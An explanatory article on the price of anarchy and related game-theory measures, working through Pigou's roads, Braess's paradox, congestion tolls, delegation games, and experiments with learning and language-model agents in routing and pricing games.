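# When AI agents that each serve their own user produce bad outcomes together: congestion, collusion, arms races and the price of anarchy

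## Games between agents, equilibrium and the price of anarchy

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by picking a route, setting a price, placing a bid or negotiating a contract. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Much of the work on AI safety concerns one agent and one principal, and the risk that the agent will do something its principal does not want. But when many agents with different principals use the same roads, servers and markets, each agent can do its own job well and the combined result can still be bad for all the principals, or for people who have no agent. Economists have studied outcomes like these among people and firms for about a century, under headings such as congestion, collusion and arms races. Game theory provides terms for describing them and, in some cases, a way to measure how bad they are.

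Firms already authorise agents built on large language models to bargain with suppliers, and the agents' offers and acceptances settle the terms of real contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines such agents and evaluates each by whether it advances its principal's economic interests. That test is sensible for one agent, but two agents can each do the best they can for their principals and leave both principals poorer.

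### Two agents that do their jobs

Two shops sell the same downloadable map, which costs nothing to supply. Each shop has a pricing agent, and each agent must post either £4 or £2 for the day without seeing what the other posts. Of 100 possible customers, 80 will pay up to £4 and the other 20 up to £2. Customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. The day's takings are as follows.

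| | Shop 2 posts £4 | Shop 2 posts £2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 posts £4 | £160 each | Shop 1: £0; shop 2: £200 |
| Shop 1 posts £2 | Shop 1: £200; shop 2: £0 | £100 each |

If the rival posts £4, shop 1's agent earns £200 by posting £2 and £160 by posting £4. If the rival posts £2, it earns £100 by posting £2 and nothing by posting £4. So it posts £2 whatever it expects the rival to do. The other agent does the same, and each shop takes £100 that day when both could have taken £160. Neither agent made a mistake or disobeyed, and either owner would have had grounds for complaint if their agent had posted £4.

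This pattern of payoffs is the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally defines a game as a set of possible choices for each player and a rule that assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The map game has exactly one, with both prices at £2. The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total welfare, or the lowest total cost, over everyone the analyst counts. If the analyst counts only the two shops, the optimum is for both to charge £4, for a combined payoff of £320.

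The two outcomes differ because of an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that the chooser does not take into account. If one agent cuts its price from £4 to £2 while the other keeps its price the same, the first agent's shop gains £40 and the other shop loses £160, but the first agent considers only the £40 when it sets its price.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

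Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring this kind of gap by comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the social optimum. They had in mind the internet, where users and service providers act without an authority that could steer traffic towards, say, the smallest total delay. They called the measure the "coordination ratio". The now-standard name, the price of anarchy, came from a later paper of Papadimitriou's, according to the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009). Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst because they wanted to know how much a system can lose through lack of coordination.

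For costs and for welfare the definitions are:

- price of anarchy (costs) = cost of the worst equilibrium ÷ cost of the social optimum, a ratio of 1 or more;
- price of anarchy (welfare) = welfare at the worst equilibrium ÷ welfare at the social optimum, a share of 1 or less.

In the map game, the price of anarchy is 200/320, or 0.625, if we count only the shops. The measure was first applied to internet links in 1999, and *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies it to markets of AI agents.

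The price of stability is the same ratio as the price of anarchy, but with the best equilibrium in place of the worst. The two are equal in the map game, which has only one equilibrium, but they can differ in a game with two. The following example is adapted, with new numbers, from *The Price of Anarchy*, lecture notes by Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026). Ten agents each need a data link for the day. One link costs £10 in total and another, no better, costs £90, and the agents using a link split its cost equally. If all ten use the cheap link, they pay £1 each and none of them gains by switching. If all ten use the expensive link, they pay £9 each, and again none gains by switching, because an agent that moved alone to the cheap link would pay the whole £10. These are the only two equilibria if no agent chooses at random. The price of anarchy is 90/10 = 9 and the price of stability is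 10/10 = 1.

If the expensive link cost £100, an agent that moved alone would break even and the price of anarchy would reach 10, the number of agents. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in cost-sharing games of this kind never exceeds the number of agents, n. The proof uses the fact that, at an equilibrium, no agent gains by moving to the path it would have in the optimum. Even if an agent had to pay for that whole path alone, it would pay at most n times its share in the optimum. Each agent therefore pays at most n times its optimal share at equilibrium, so the total cost is at most n times the optimal total.

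Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, who named the measure in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, explain why the best equilibrium matters to someone designing a network protocol. The designer can suggest a solution to all the users at once but cannot stop them from leaving it. The best the designer can do is therefore to suggest the cheapest solution that no user will leave, which is the best equilibrium.

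Even the best equilibrium can cost much more than the optimum. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, ten agents can share a link that costs slightly over £1, and each also has a private link: £1 for agent 1, 50p for agent 2, and so on down to 10p for agent 10. The total cost is lowest if all ten share. But each would then pay slightly over 10p, so agent 10 switches to its private link. The remaining nine now pay slightly over 11.1p each, which is more than agent 9's private link costs, so agent 9 leaves too. The others follow in turn until every agent uses its private link, at a total cost of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about £2.93. This is the only equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that the price of stability in such games with n agents never exceeds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

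### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of congestion goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A thousand drivers want to get from one town to another. A wide road takes one minute however many people use it. A narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it's nearly instant when almost empty and takes a minute when everybody is on it.

No driver can lose by choosing the narrow road, because at its most crowded it takes as long as the wide one. So all 1,000 take it, each spends one minute, and the total is 1,000 driver-minutes. (An equilibrium with a single driver on the wide road also exists, since that driver is indifferent. It hardly changes the total.)

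Now suppose somebody could assign the roads. With x drivers on the narrow road, the total is

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) driver-minutes.

The total is smallest at x = 500, where the narrow road contributes 250 and the wide road 500, making 750. The price of anarchy is 1000/750 = 4/3.

The externality causes the whole gap. When everyone is on the narrow road, each driver slows each of the other 999 by a thousandth of a minute, which adds up to almost a full minute. Drivers ignore this delay when choosing a road. If they counted it, the narrow road would seem to take about twice as long, and they would stop joining it once 500 were on it.

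At the optimum, half the drivers take a minute, as they do at the equilibrium, and the other half take thirty seconds, so nobody is worse off. The optimum is still unstable, because any driver on the wide road could save almost half a minute by switching. Navigation software does not solve this problem if each agent correctly minimises its own passenger's travel time. In some larger networks, selfish routing can also lead to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey longer.

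### What a figure depends on

The price of anarchy of 4/3 in the two-road example depends on the roads and on three choices by the analyst: whose welfare to count, which kind of equilibrium to look for, and whether to assume that the players reach an equilibrium.

The map game shows how much hangs on whose welfare counts. When both shops charge £4, the customers who buy pay exactly what the map is worth to them and are no better off for having it. When both charge £2, eighty customers each get something worth £4 for half that, a gain of £160 in all. Add the customers to the sum and the high-price outcome is worth £320, while the low-price outcome is worth £360, the most that any outcome in the game can give. The price of anarchy goes from 0.625 to 1. The agents and their choices are the same as before, and what was a failure of cooperation between sellers is now competition working as it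 should. (When pricing agents do manage to hold prices up by reacting to each other without any agreement, economists speak of tacit collusion.)

The price of anarchy can also depend greatly on whether it is measured for an individual agent or for the whole system. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou study agents that send traffic over m identical parallel links, where the delay on a link equals the traffic on it. At any equilibrium, a single agent's expected delay is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum, which is less than double. But for the expected load on the busiest link, the worst-case ratio to the optimum grows without limit as links are added, roughly in proportion to log m / log log m.

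In the same model, the price of anarchy depends on which kinds of equilibrium are counted. Suppose two agents, each with one unit of traffic, choose between two identical links. In a pure equilibrium, where each agent makes a definite choice, they use different links. Each link carries one unit, which is optimal, and neither agent gains by switching. In a mixed equilibrium, where agents randomise, each flips a coin. Both links then have the same expected delay for each agent, so again neither gains by changing. Half the time they choose the same link and it carries two units, so the expected load on the busiest link is 1.5. The price of anarchy here is therefore 1 if only pure equilibria are counted and 3/2 if mixed ones are included. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that it never exceeds 3/2 for two identical links, whatever the number of agents.

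Some games have no pure equilibrium from which to calculate a price of anarchy. In *Network Design with Weighted Players*, Chen and Roughgarden (2006) construct one with only three players, who split the cost of network links in proportion to their traffic. They then compare several substitutes, including the approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut its cost by more than a stated factor by switching, and the correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a choice to each player and none gains by ignoring it. Every mixed equilibrium is also a correlated one, so the worst correlated equilibrium is at least as bad as the worst mixed one, and the best is at least as good. The price of anarchy for a single game can therefore depend on which kind of equilibrium is used.

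Play may not reach an equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou concede that a Nash equilibrium is "not trivial to reach without coordination". Suppose that a second narrow road replaces Pigou's wide one, and that all 1,000 navigation agents read the same traffic report. If everyone starts on the first road, the report shows the second one empty, so everyone switches. After the next report, they all switch back. Each round takes 1,000 driver-minutes, while an even split, which is both the optimum and the only pure equilibrium, would take 500. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 1, yet the drivers spend twice the necessary time on the road. For experiments, it is safer to report an observed cost ratio, meaning the measured cost divided by the optimal cost, whether or not play reached an equilibrium.

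In routing games like Pigou's and in the equal-split games above, agents that revise their choices one at a time, each to its own advantage, must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues show that in the cost-sharing case this can take a number of moves exponential in the number of agents, so the guarantee may be of little practical use. Coming close to an equilibrium is also not always enough to ensure a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone the best possible payoff, but in which two agents that each miss their best reply by a tiny fraction can end up with almost nothing.

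The prices that language model agents reach seem to depend on how the agents are deployed. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some deployments lead to prices near the monopoly level, while others converge to the equilibrium of the one-shot pricing game. The deployments that converge to this equilibrium give agents summarised price histories and let them see rivals' prices.

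### Delegation games

So far each agent's payoffs have been the same as its principal's. Real agents may pursue something slightly different, and then a bad outcome has two possible sources. Sourbut and colleagues separate them using a delegation game, which has one set of choices but two sets of payoffs, those the agents act on and those the principals receive. The sources are control problems, where an agent fails to act as its principal would want, and cooperation problems, where the agents fail to work well together. Either can come from alignment (the players want different things) or from capabilities (they want the right things but are bad at getting them).

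In the running example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road, with a congestion penalty if both choose the same one.

| Car 1, car 2 | Payoffs the cars act on | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

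Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 5 between them out of a possible 10. A good part of the trouble is control. On a scale where 0 means opposite preferences and 1 means identical ones, car 2 scores 5/6 against its passenger and car 1 only 1/3, since its passenger never does worse by the sea. If each car acted on its passenger's real preferences, car 1 on the beachfront and car 2 on the autobahn would be an equilibrium, with the full 10. (The reverse assignment, worth 6, would also survive, but only on ties.)

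Better-aligned agents more or less solve the problem in this example, but they don't in general. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which control is perfect, meaning that each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays its best reply. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. For example, each principal might get 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector's principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and its welfare is lower than that of mutual cooperation by 98% of the range between the worst and best conceivable welfare. Moving 0.99 closer to 1 and 0.01 closer to 0 brings the loss as near to 100% as one likes.

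The loss also does not require principals with sharply opposed interests. A second construction uses the traveller's dilemma, in which each player always gains a little by undercutting the other by one step, so only the lowest step is stable. As the number of steps grows, the players' preferences over outcomes become almost identical, yet the share of welfare lost at the only equilibrium approaches 100%.

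This is why the framework needs a separate measure of collective capability. The measure borrows from the price of anarchy and records how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best total they could reach. Even perfect scores on capability and on each agent's alignment with its principal guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. The total can still fall short if the agents' payoffs weigh the principals differently than the analyst does. In experiments on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each, the researchers varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy in small games.

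In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to whatever the other player does. Sourbut and colleagues say in a footnote that there is nothing else to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better means of cooperating would not have been in one to begin with. Commitments, communication, norms and institutions can all provide such means by changing the available choices or their payoffs. A binding agreement to post £4 would be one such means for the two map shops. It would raise their joint takings by £120 a day and cost their customers £160.

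## Selfish routing and the road that slows everyone

On Pigou's two roads, the best assignment would shorten the trip for half the drivers and leave it unchanged for the rest. In 1968 Dietrich Braess described a network in which selfish routing makes everyone's trip longer once a new road opens.

A thousand drivers travel from a western town to an eastern one by a north route or a south route. The north route starts with a narrow road, which takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers are on it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes one minute. The south route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. At equilibrium, 500 drivers take each route and every trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 minutes, which is also the social optimum.

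Now somebody opens a link from the middle of the north route to the middle of the south route, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can take the narrow road out of town, cross over, and finish on the other narrow road. The first driver to try this needs 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 minute, half a minute less than everyone else. Others follow, and once all 1,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes a full minute and every trip takes 2 minutes.

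Going back doesn't help. A driver who returns to the north route still spends one minute on the first narrow road, which everybody uses, and another on the wide road, so the trip takes two minutes again. The south route also takes two minutes.

It would make no difference if some of the others went back too. Suppose a share u of the drivers takes the north route. They start on the same narrow road as the drivers who use the link, so only the second half of the trip differs. The north drivers then spend 1 minute on the wide road, while the link drivers spend 1 − u minutes on a narrow road that carries everyone except the north drivers. The link therefore saves u minutes (ignoring the thousandth of a minute that a single driver adds). In the same way, it beats the south route by the share of drivers on that route. So the link is never slower, and it is strictly faster than any other route that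 has drivers on it.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) note in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the optimum stays at 1.5 minutes after the link opens, because using the link cannot lower the total travel time. The price of anarchy rises from 1 to 2/1.5 = 4/3.

The harm depends on how busy the network is. With 600 drivers, the new link cuts each trip from 1.3 minutes to 1.2. With 900, it lengthens each trip from 1.45 minutes to 1.8. The link starts to slow traffic at about 667 drivers.

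The effect also has a mechanical counterpart, which Roughgarden and Tardos credit to Cohen and Horowitz. A weight hangs from an arrangement of strings and springs, and cutting one taut string makes the weight rise.

### Why 4/3 is the worst case for linear delays

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 if each road's delay is linear in its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Pigou's roads and Braess's network both reach this bound, which has a short proof that uses only one inequality.

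Let each road have delay a·x + b when it carries traffic x, with a and b at least zero. Write f for the road's traffic at equilibrium and g for its traffic at the optimum. Adding up over all the roads, the two total costs are

E = Σ (a·f + b)·f at equilibrium, and O = Σ (a·g + b)·g at the optimum.

Freeze every road's delay at its equilibrium value. At those delays every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving the drivers to their optimal routes cannot lower the total:

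E ≤ Σ (a·f + b)·g.

The awkward term on the right is a·f·g, which mixes the two patterns of traffic. It satisfies

a·f·g ≤ a·g² + a·f²/4,

because the right side minus the left side is a·(g − f/2)², and a square is never negative. Substituting gives

E ≤ Σ (a·g² + b·g) + ¼ Σ a·f² ≤ O + E/4.

So three quarters of E is at most O, and E is at most 4/3 of O.

Roughgarden and Tardos's own proof was longer. They showed that halving the equilibrium traffic on every road gives an optimal routing for half as many drivers, with a total travel time of at least E/4. Putting the other half of the drivers back adds at least another E/2, so no routing of all the drivers can have a total travel time below three quarters of E.

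Neither proof depends on the layout of the road network, so the same bound holds for two roads or a whole country, with any number of starting points and destinations. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that if no road's travel time has a fixed part (b = 0 everywhere), selfish routing is already optimal. The loss in the two examples comes from combining roads that congest with roads that don't.

Linearity, however, matters a great deal. Suppose the narrow road in Pigou's example takes x^p minutes, where x is now the share of drivers on it. At equilibrium everyone still takes the narrow road, and each trip lasts one minute. But when p is large, the narrow road is very fast until it is nearly full, so keeping a few drivers off it saves time for almost everyone. With p = 10, the best assignment leaves about 79% of drivers on the narrow road, where each trip takes only an eleventh of a minute.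 The optimal average is 1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p), so the price of anarchy is about 1.6 for p = 2, 3.5 for p = 10 and 18 for p = 100, and it grows without limit as p increases.

Roughgarden and Tardos do give a guarantee for such roads, as long as delays are continuous and never fall when traffic rises. The total delay at equilibrium is at most the lowest possible total delay for twice as many drivers. In the example with a very large p, a planner could route 1,000 drivers with almost no total delay. With 2,000 drivers, about half would have to use the wide road, and the total would be about 1,000 driver-minutes, the same as the original 1,000 drivers spend at equilibrium.

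### A few large players

The 4/3 bound also assumes that no single driver noticeably affects the delay on a road. In a network with only a few users, each one does, and the worst ratio for linear delays rises to 5/2.

Three drivers are enough to reach it. There are six stretches of road, A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, and each takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Driver 1 can use A1 and B1, or else make a detour over A2, A3 and B2. The other two have the same options with the numbers moved round, so a detour always covers both of the other drivers' A stretches and the next driver's B stretch. If nobody detours, every trip takes 2 minutes. If everybody does, each A stretch carries two drivers and each B stretch one, so every trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A driver who gives up the detour alone becomes the third on its own A stretch and the second on its own B stretch, which is 5 minutes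 again. So the detours are an equilibrium, at 15 minutes in total against 6. (The short routes are an equilibrium too, so here the price of stability is 1.)

Two teams proved independently that 5/2 is the maximum. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that their proof, like many others, has a common form, which he calls a smoothness argument. Take any two outcomes of a game, s and o. Let one player switch from its choice in s to its choice in o while all the others stay put, note what it would pay, and undo the switch. Do this for each player. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes,

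sum of what the switchers would pay ≤ λ · cost(o) + μ · cost(s).

Let s be an equilibrium and o the optimum. Nobody gains by switching, so cost(s) is at most the sum on the left. Therefore cost(s) ≤ λ · cost(o) + μ · cost(s). If μ is below 1, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

For linear delays, consider a road with x players in s and y players in o. At most y players switch onto it, and each of them finds at most x + 1 players there, itself included. Their total delay on the road is at most (a·(x + 1) + b)·y. For non-negative integers x and y, y·(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·x². Summing over the roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives a bound of (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2. The proof of 4/3 for negligible drivers has the same form, with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4.

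### Learners that never settle

Software that learns from experience may never reach an equilibrium, so a bound that holds only at equilibrium may be of little use to the software's users. Smoothness bounds apply more widely because the smoothness condition holds for every outcome s. The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to establish that no player would have done better with one fixed choice, its part in the optimum.

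A no-regret learner gives almost the same assurance. Regret here means how much less an agent would have paid over a whole run if it had stuck to the best single choice throughout, and a no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round tends to zero. Several simple algorithms achieve this. If every player uses one, then over many rounds the players' average cost is at most what they would have paid by always making their optimal choices against the others' actual play, plus a vanishing remainder. Applying the smoothness condition to each round and averaging gives

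average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × optimal cost + a remainder that tends to zero.

Roughgarden gives an example in which play never settles. Four players each choose one of six links, numbered 0 to 5, and the delay on a link equals the number of players using it. At a pure equilibrium, the players are on four different links and each has a delay of 1. But they could also cycle forever through all the outcomes in which they occupy exactly the even links or exactly the odd ones, with two players on one link and one on each of the others. Each player's delay then averages 1.5. Staying on any single link would have given the same average, so no player has any regret. The average delay is 1.5 times the lowest possible, well within the bound of 5/2.

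Many games have no useful smoothness bound. Roughgarden mentions games in which players build a network by choosing whom to connect to. If one player switches to its choice in the optimal outcome while the others keep their old ones, the network may become disconnected, which makes the cost infinite. In other games the bound exists but is loose. With a finite number of players on parallel links and linear delays, the worst pure equilibrium has 4/3 the total delay of the optimum. No smoothness argument can prove this, because a smoothness bound also covers mixed equilibria, and some of those are worse.

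The guarantee also weakens when players make mistakes. If each player could still cut its delay by a factor of up to 1 + ε, the 5/2 becomes 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). This is about 2.9 for ε = 0.1, and once ε reaches 2, these values of λ and μ give no bound. In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden work out exactly which patterns of play smoothness bounds always cover, and the set is somewhat larger than the patterns no-regret learners produce. An algorithm with no guarantee on its regret may produce play outside this set. Even where the bound applies, it limits only the total delay, so one player can bear most of it.

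### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A bound on the loss does nothing to reduce it. A toll can reduce it, by making drivers count the delay they cause others.

Let c(x) be the delay on a road with x drivers. The drivers' total delay is x·c(x), and one more driver raises it by the derivative,

c(x) + x·c'(x).

The first term, c(x), is the new driver's own travel time. The second, x·c'(x), is the extra delay for the x drivers already there, which the new driver ignores. A toll equal to the second term, in units of time, makes each driver face the full amount. Roughgarden and Tardos restate a result from the 1950s that if x·c(x) is convex on every road, a routing is optimal exactly when it would be an equilibrium with delays of c(x) + x·c'(x). With the toll, drivers choose routes as if those were the delays, so the equilibrium is optimal.

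On Pigou's narrow road, c(x) = x/1000, so c'(x) = 1/1000 and the toll is x/1000 minutes. Traffic on the wide road never slows, so that road has no toll. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when x/1000 + x/1000 = 1, which gives x = 500, the optimum. There the toll is half a minute, or 10p for a driver who values a minute at 20p.

Drivers gain nothing from this unless the toll collector spends the money on them. Those on the wide road still take a minute, and those on the narrow road take half a minute and pay a toll equivalent to another half-minute. The toll collector receives the entire value of the 250 driver-minutes saved.

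In Braess's network, the toll on each narrow road comes to half a minute when 500 drivers use it. A trip over the link costs 2 minutes, half of it driving and half tolls. The north and south routes also cost 2 minutes, with half a minute of driving on the narrow road, a half-minute toll, and a minute on the other road. Nobody gains by using the link, and trips take 1.5 minutes again. Closing the link would also bring trips back to 1.5 minutes, but on a quiet day with 400 drivers it would slow everyone down. The tolls would fall with the traffic, so all 400 could still use the link.

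To set such a toll, an authority must know how many drivers are on each road, how much one more driver would add to the delay, and how much drivers value their time. Suppose it charges 10p on Pigou's narrow road, but drivers value a minute at 40p. The toll is then equivalent to a quarter-minute delay, so 750 drivers take the narrow road and the total is 812.5 driver-minutes, when 750 was possible. If they value a minute at only 10p, the toll is equivalent to a full minute, so the narrow road empties and the total is back to 1,000. A navigation agent that minimises travel time and ignores tolls would not respond to the charge.

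A designer may have to act before knowing how much traffic there will be. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* studies a designer who deliberately slows some roads before an adversary chooses the number of drivers. This can bring the worst-case ratio below 4/3, even when the added delay is counted.

### Q-learners on Braess's network

Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, put 100 learning agents on Braess's network with the link open. Each agent kept an estimate of the travel time on each of the three routes and took the route with the lowest estimate, except that it picked at random 1% of the time. After each trip, it moved its estimate for that route towards the time it observed. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, set how far the estimate moved. The agents knew nothing about each other.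 The researchers ran each setting 40 times, for 100,000 rounds each time.

The agents did not settle at the equilibrium. Average travel time dropped suddenly from near 2 towards 1.5, rose slowly as agents moved back onto the link, and dropped again. Carissimo and colleagues attribute these cycles to delayed learning, because an agent updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken and its estimates for the other two go out of date. Fast learners had shorter cycles and lower average travel times, with the best results when all agents used the same learning rate of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At a rate of 0.01, the agents spent long periods near the equilibrium.

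These agents' average trip is shorter than at equilibrium because they serve their own users imperfectly. On this network the link is never slower, so an agent that takes another route while others do the same is missing a shorter trip. The time it loses compared with always taking the link is its regret. If the agents were no-regret learners, nearly all of them would eventually take the link, and each trip would take 2 minutes.

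That makes it fragile, as the researchers found when they let one agent's designer choose a different learning rate from the rest. With the other 99 at 0.6, an agent with a rate of about 0.01 had shorter trips than the average, apparently because a slow learner averages out the noise that the fast ones create. If everybody else was slow, it paid to be fast. Carissimo and colleagues found no single learning rate that all the designers would keep if each chose for its own agent. (They compare the deviating agent with the group's average and not with what it would have got by conforming, but among 100 agents the two should be close.)

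Better information caused a similar problem. When the agents could learn from the routes they had not taken, each did best by using that data. But the more they all used it, the worse the average outcome became. When they updated every estimate at the same speed, the cycles disappeared. The researchers suggest that a traffic authority that can't set the learning rates might do well to slow the sharing of such data.

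A new road can also benefit some agents more than others when they learn at different speeds. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulate two groups of 100 commuters who start from different places and learn at different rates. They track a "Price of Learning", the expected cost of the agents' current behaviour divided by the optimal cost. In their version of Braess's network, the new link raises the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400. New links do not always cause this paradox. In their simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, the North–South line cuts the total equilibrium cost from 9,700 to 7,349, and the equilibrium is optimal both before and after. But in the simulations, faster learners took a larger share of the gains from new routes before the others had adapted.

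### Eighteen language models and a bridge

A language model remembers earlier rounds only through what its prompt contains, so someone has to decide how the prompt describes them. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games*, tested how much that decision matters. They copied a 2009 laboratory experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, in which 18 people repeatedly chose routes, but replaced the people with 18 agents running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Each game lasted 40 rounds. Every agent received the rules, a request to think step by step and the goal of maximising its own payoff.

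Each of the two routes has one narrow road and one wide road. An agent loses 10 points on a narrow road for every agent using it, and 210 points on a wide road regardless of traffic. Without a bridge, nine agents take each route at equilibrium and each loses 300 points. When a free bridge joins the two narrow roads, all 18 agents use it at equilibrium and each loses 360. The lowest possible average loss with the bridge is about 298 points, when two to four agents use it. The price of anarchy (the equilibrium average divided by the lowest possible average) is therefore about 1.21.

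The researchers described past rounds to the agents in eight ways, combining three choices. An agent saw either the full transcript of the game, including its own earlier reasoning, or a summary of the rounds. It learned either its payoff or its regret, meaning how much more the best route would have earned in that round. It saw either just its own choices or also how many agents had taken each route. The average number of agents on the bridge, out of 18, was as follows:

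| What the agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoff, own route only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

The human subjects averaged 14.82, and two standard no-regret algorithms averaged about 13.8. On the same network, the same model ranged from mostly avoiding the bridge to playing the equilibrium almost perfectly, depending on how the researchers described its history.

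The 4.74 may reflect short-sightedness and is not evidence of cooperation. On the network without a bridge, where the equilibrium is also the best outcome, agents with full transcripts did badly. Only about 15% of them were on the less crowded route in a typical round, against about 40% of those with summaries and 50% at equilibrium. When 18 drivers split 3 to 15, they pay 340 on average instead of 300. Goodyear and colleagues suggest, from an informal reading of the agents' reasoning, that those with full transcripts often considered only the last round. With the bridge open, the same short-sightedness may have kept many of them off it, and their payoffs were generally higher than those of agents with summaries.

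The experiment covers one model and one network, and Goodyear and colleagues suggest repeating it with models that reason at greater length. Such models might learn to use the bridge however their history is described. The researchers also changed the description for all 18 agents at once, so they did not measure what one user would gain by improving only their own agent's prompt. However, the gain can be calculated from the game's travel costs, because the bridge saves a driver at least 30 points whatever the other 17 do. Any user whose agent still avoids the bridge therefore has a reason to switch to a prompt that leads the agent to use it. If all 18 users do this, each will have a travel cost of 360 points.

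## AI agents crowding the same road, queue or service

On Braess's network, the link makes every trip longer, but a driver gains nothing by being the only one to avoid it. AI agents can also crowd a road that any one of them would do much better to leave. This can happen when many users' agents run on the same model, read the same information and draw the same conclusion. The shared resource can also be an online service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rate-limited API, which accepts only so many requests in a given time and is shared by many users' assistants.

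### Fifty drivers and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 commuters who chose between two identical roads every morning for 60 days. Each commuter was an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. When n of the N drivers take a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes, so it takes 100 minutes if everyone chooses the same road. An even split gives the lowest average, 60 minutes. If every driver tossed a coin each morning, the average would be 60.8 minutes, because the split would rarely be exactly even.

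The agents could not communicate. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and a request to consider how other drivers might react. In three of the four conditions, every agent also received the same traffic message in its prompt. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Daily message | Average trip | What the agents did |
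|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Almost all changed roads every day, together |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 min | The crowd swung between the roads, less violently |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min | They stayed near an even split |
| The same tip and a warning | 95 min | About 96% stayed on one road |

The one-sentence warning told the agents that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch to the named road, which might then become congested. Most agents therefore avoided that road, and it stayed almost empty. The next day's message named it again, with the same warning and the same result. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowd never switched roads. They coded the agents' stated reasons in one run, and 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though a model's stated reason may not be the cause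 of its choice.

Agents can align in this way even without a broadcast. In one run without messages, 29 of the 50 agents happened to be on the same road on the second day. All 29 left it the next morning, while 19 of the other 21 stayed on theirs, so the split became 2 to 48. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads each day.

### Why the crowded road is not an equilibrium

Suppose 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other. A trip on the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one driver switches, they become the fourth on the other road, and their trip takes 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, which is 68.8 minutes less. The crowded state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

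The price of anarchy compares the optimum only with equilibria, so it does not measure this loss. The only pure equilibrium here is the even split, so the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 1. Including mixed equilibria raises it to only 60.8/60, or about 1.01, in the worst case, where every agent tosses a coin. The agents' observed ratio to the optimum was 95/60, or about 1.58. The highest ratio any behaviour could produce is 100/60, or about 1.67, so the agents lost nearly as much as possible in a game with almost no loss at equilibrium. The bounds for no-regret learners don't cover these agents either, because an agent would have saved more than an hour a day by always taking the other road.

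At equilibrium on Braess's network, each agent already serves its user as well as it can, and only a change to the network or the payoffs can help. On the two roads, a better agent would help its own user and nearly everyone else. If one of the 47 drivers on the crowded road switches to the other, that driver saves 68.8 minutes, the 46 left behind save 1.6 minutes each, and the 3 already on the other road lose 1.6 minutes each. Together, the 50 drivers save 137.6 minutes. A toll on the crowded road would give the agents another reason to leave it, but they already fail to act on the 68.8 minutes they could save by switching.

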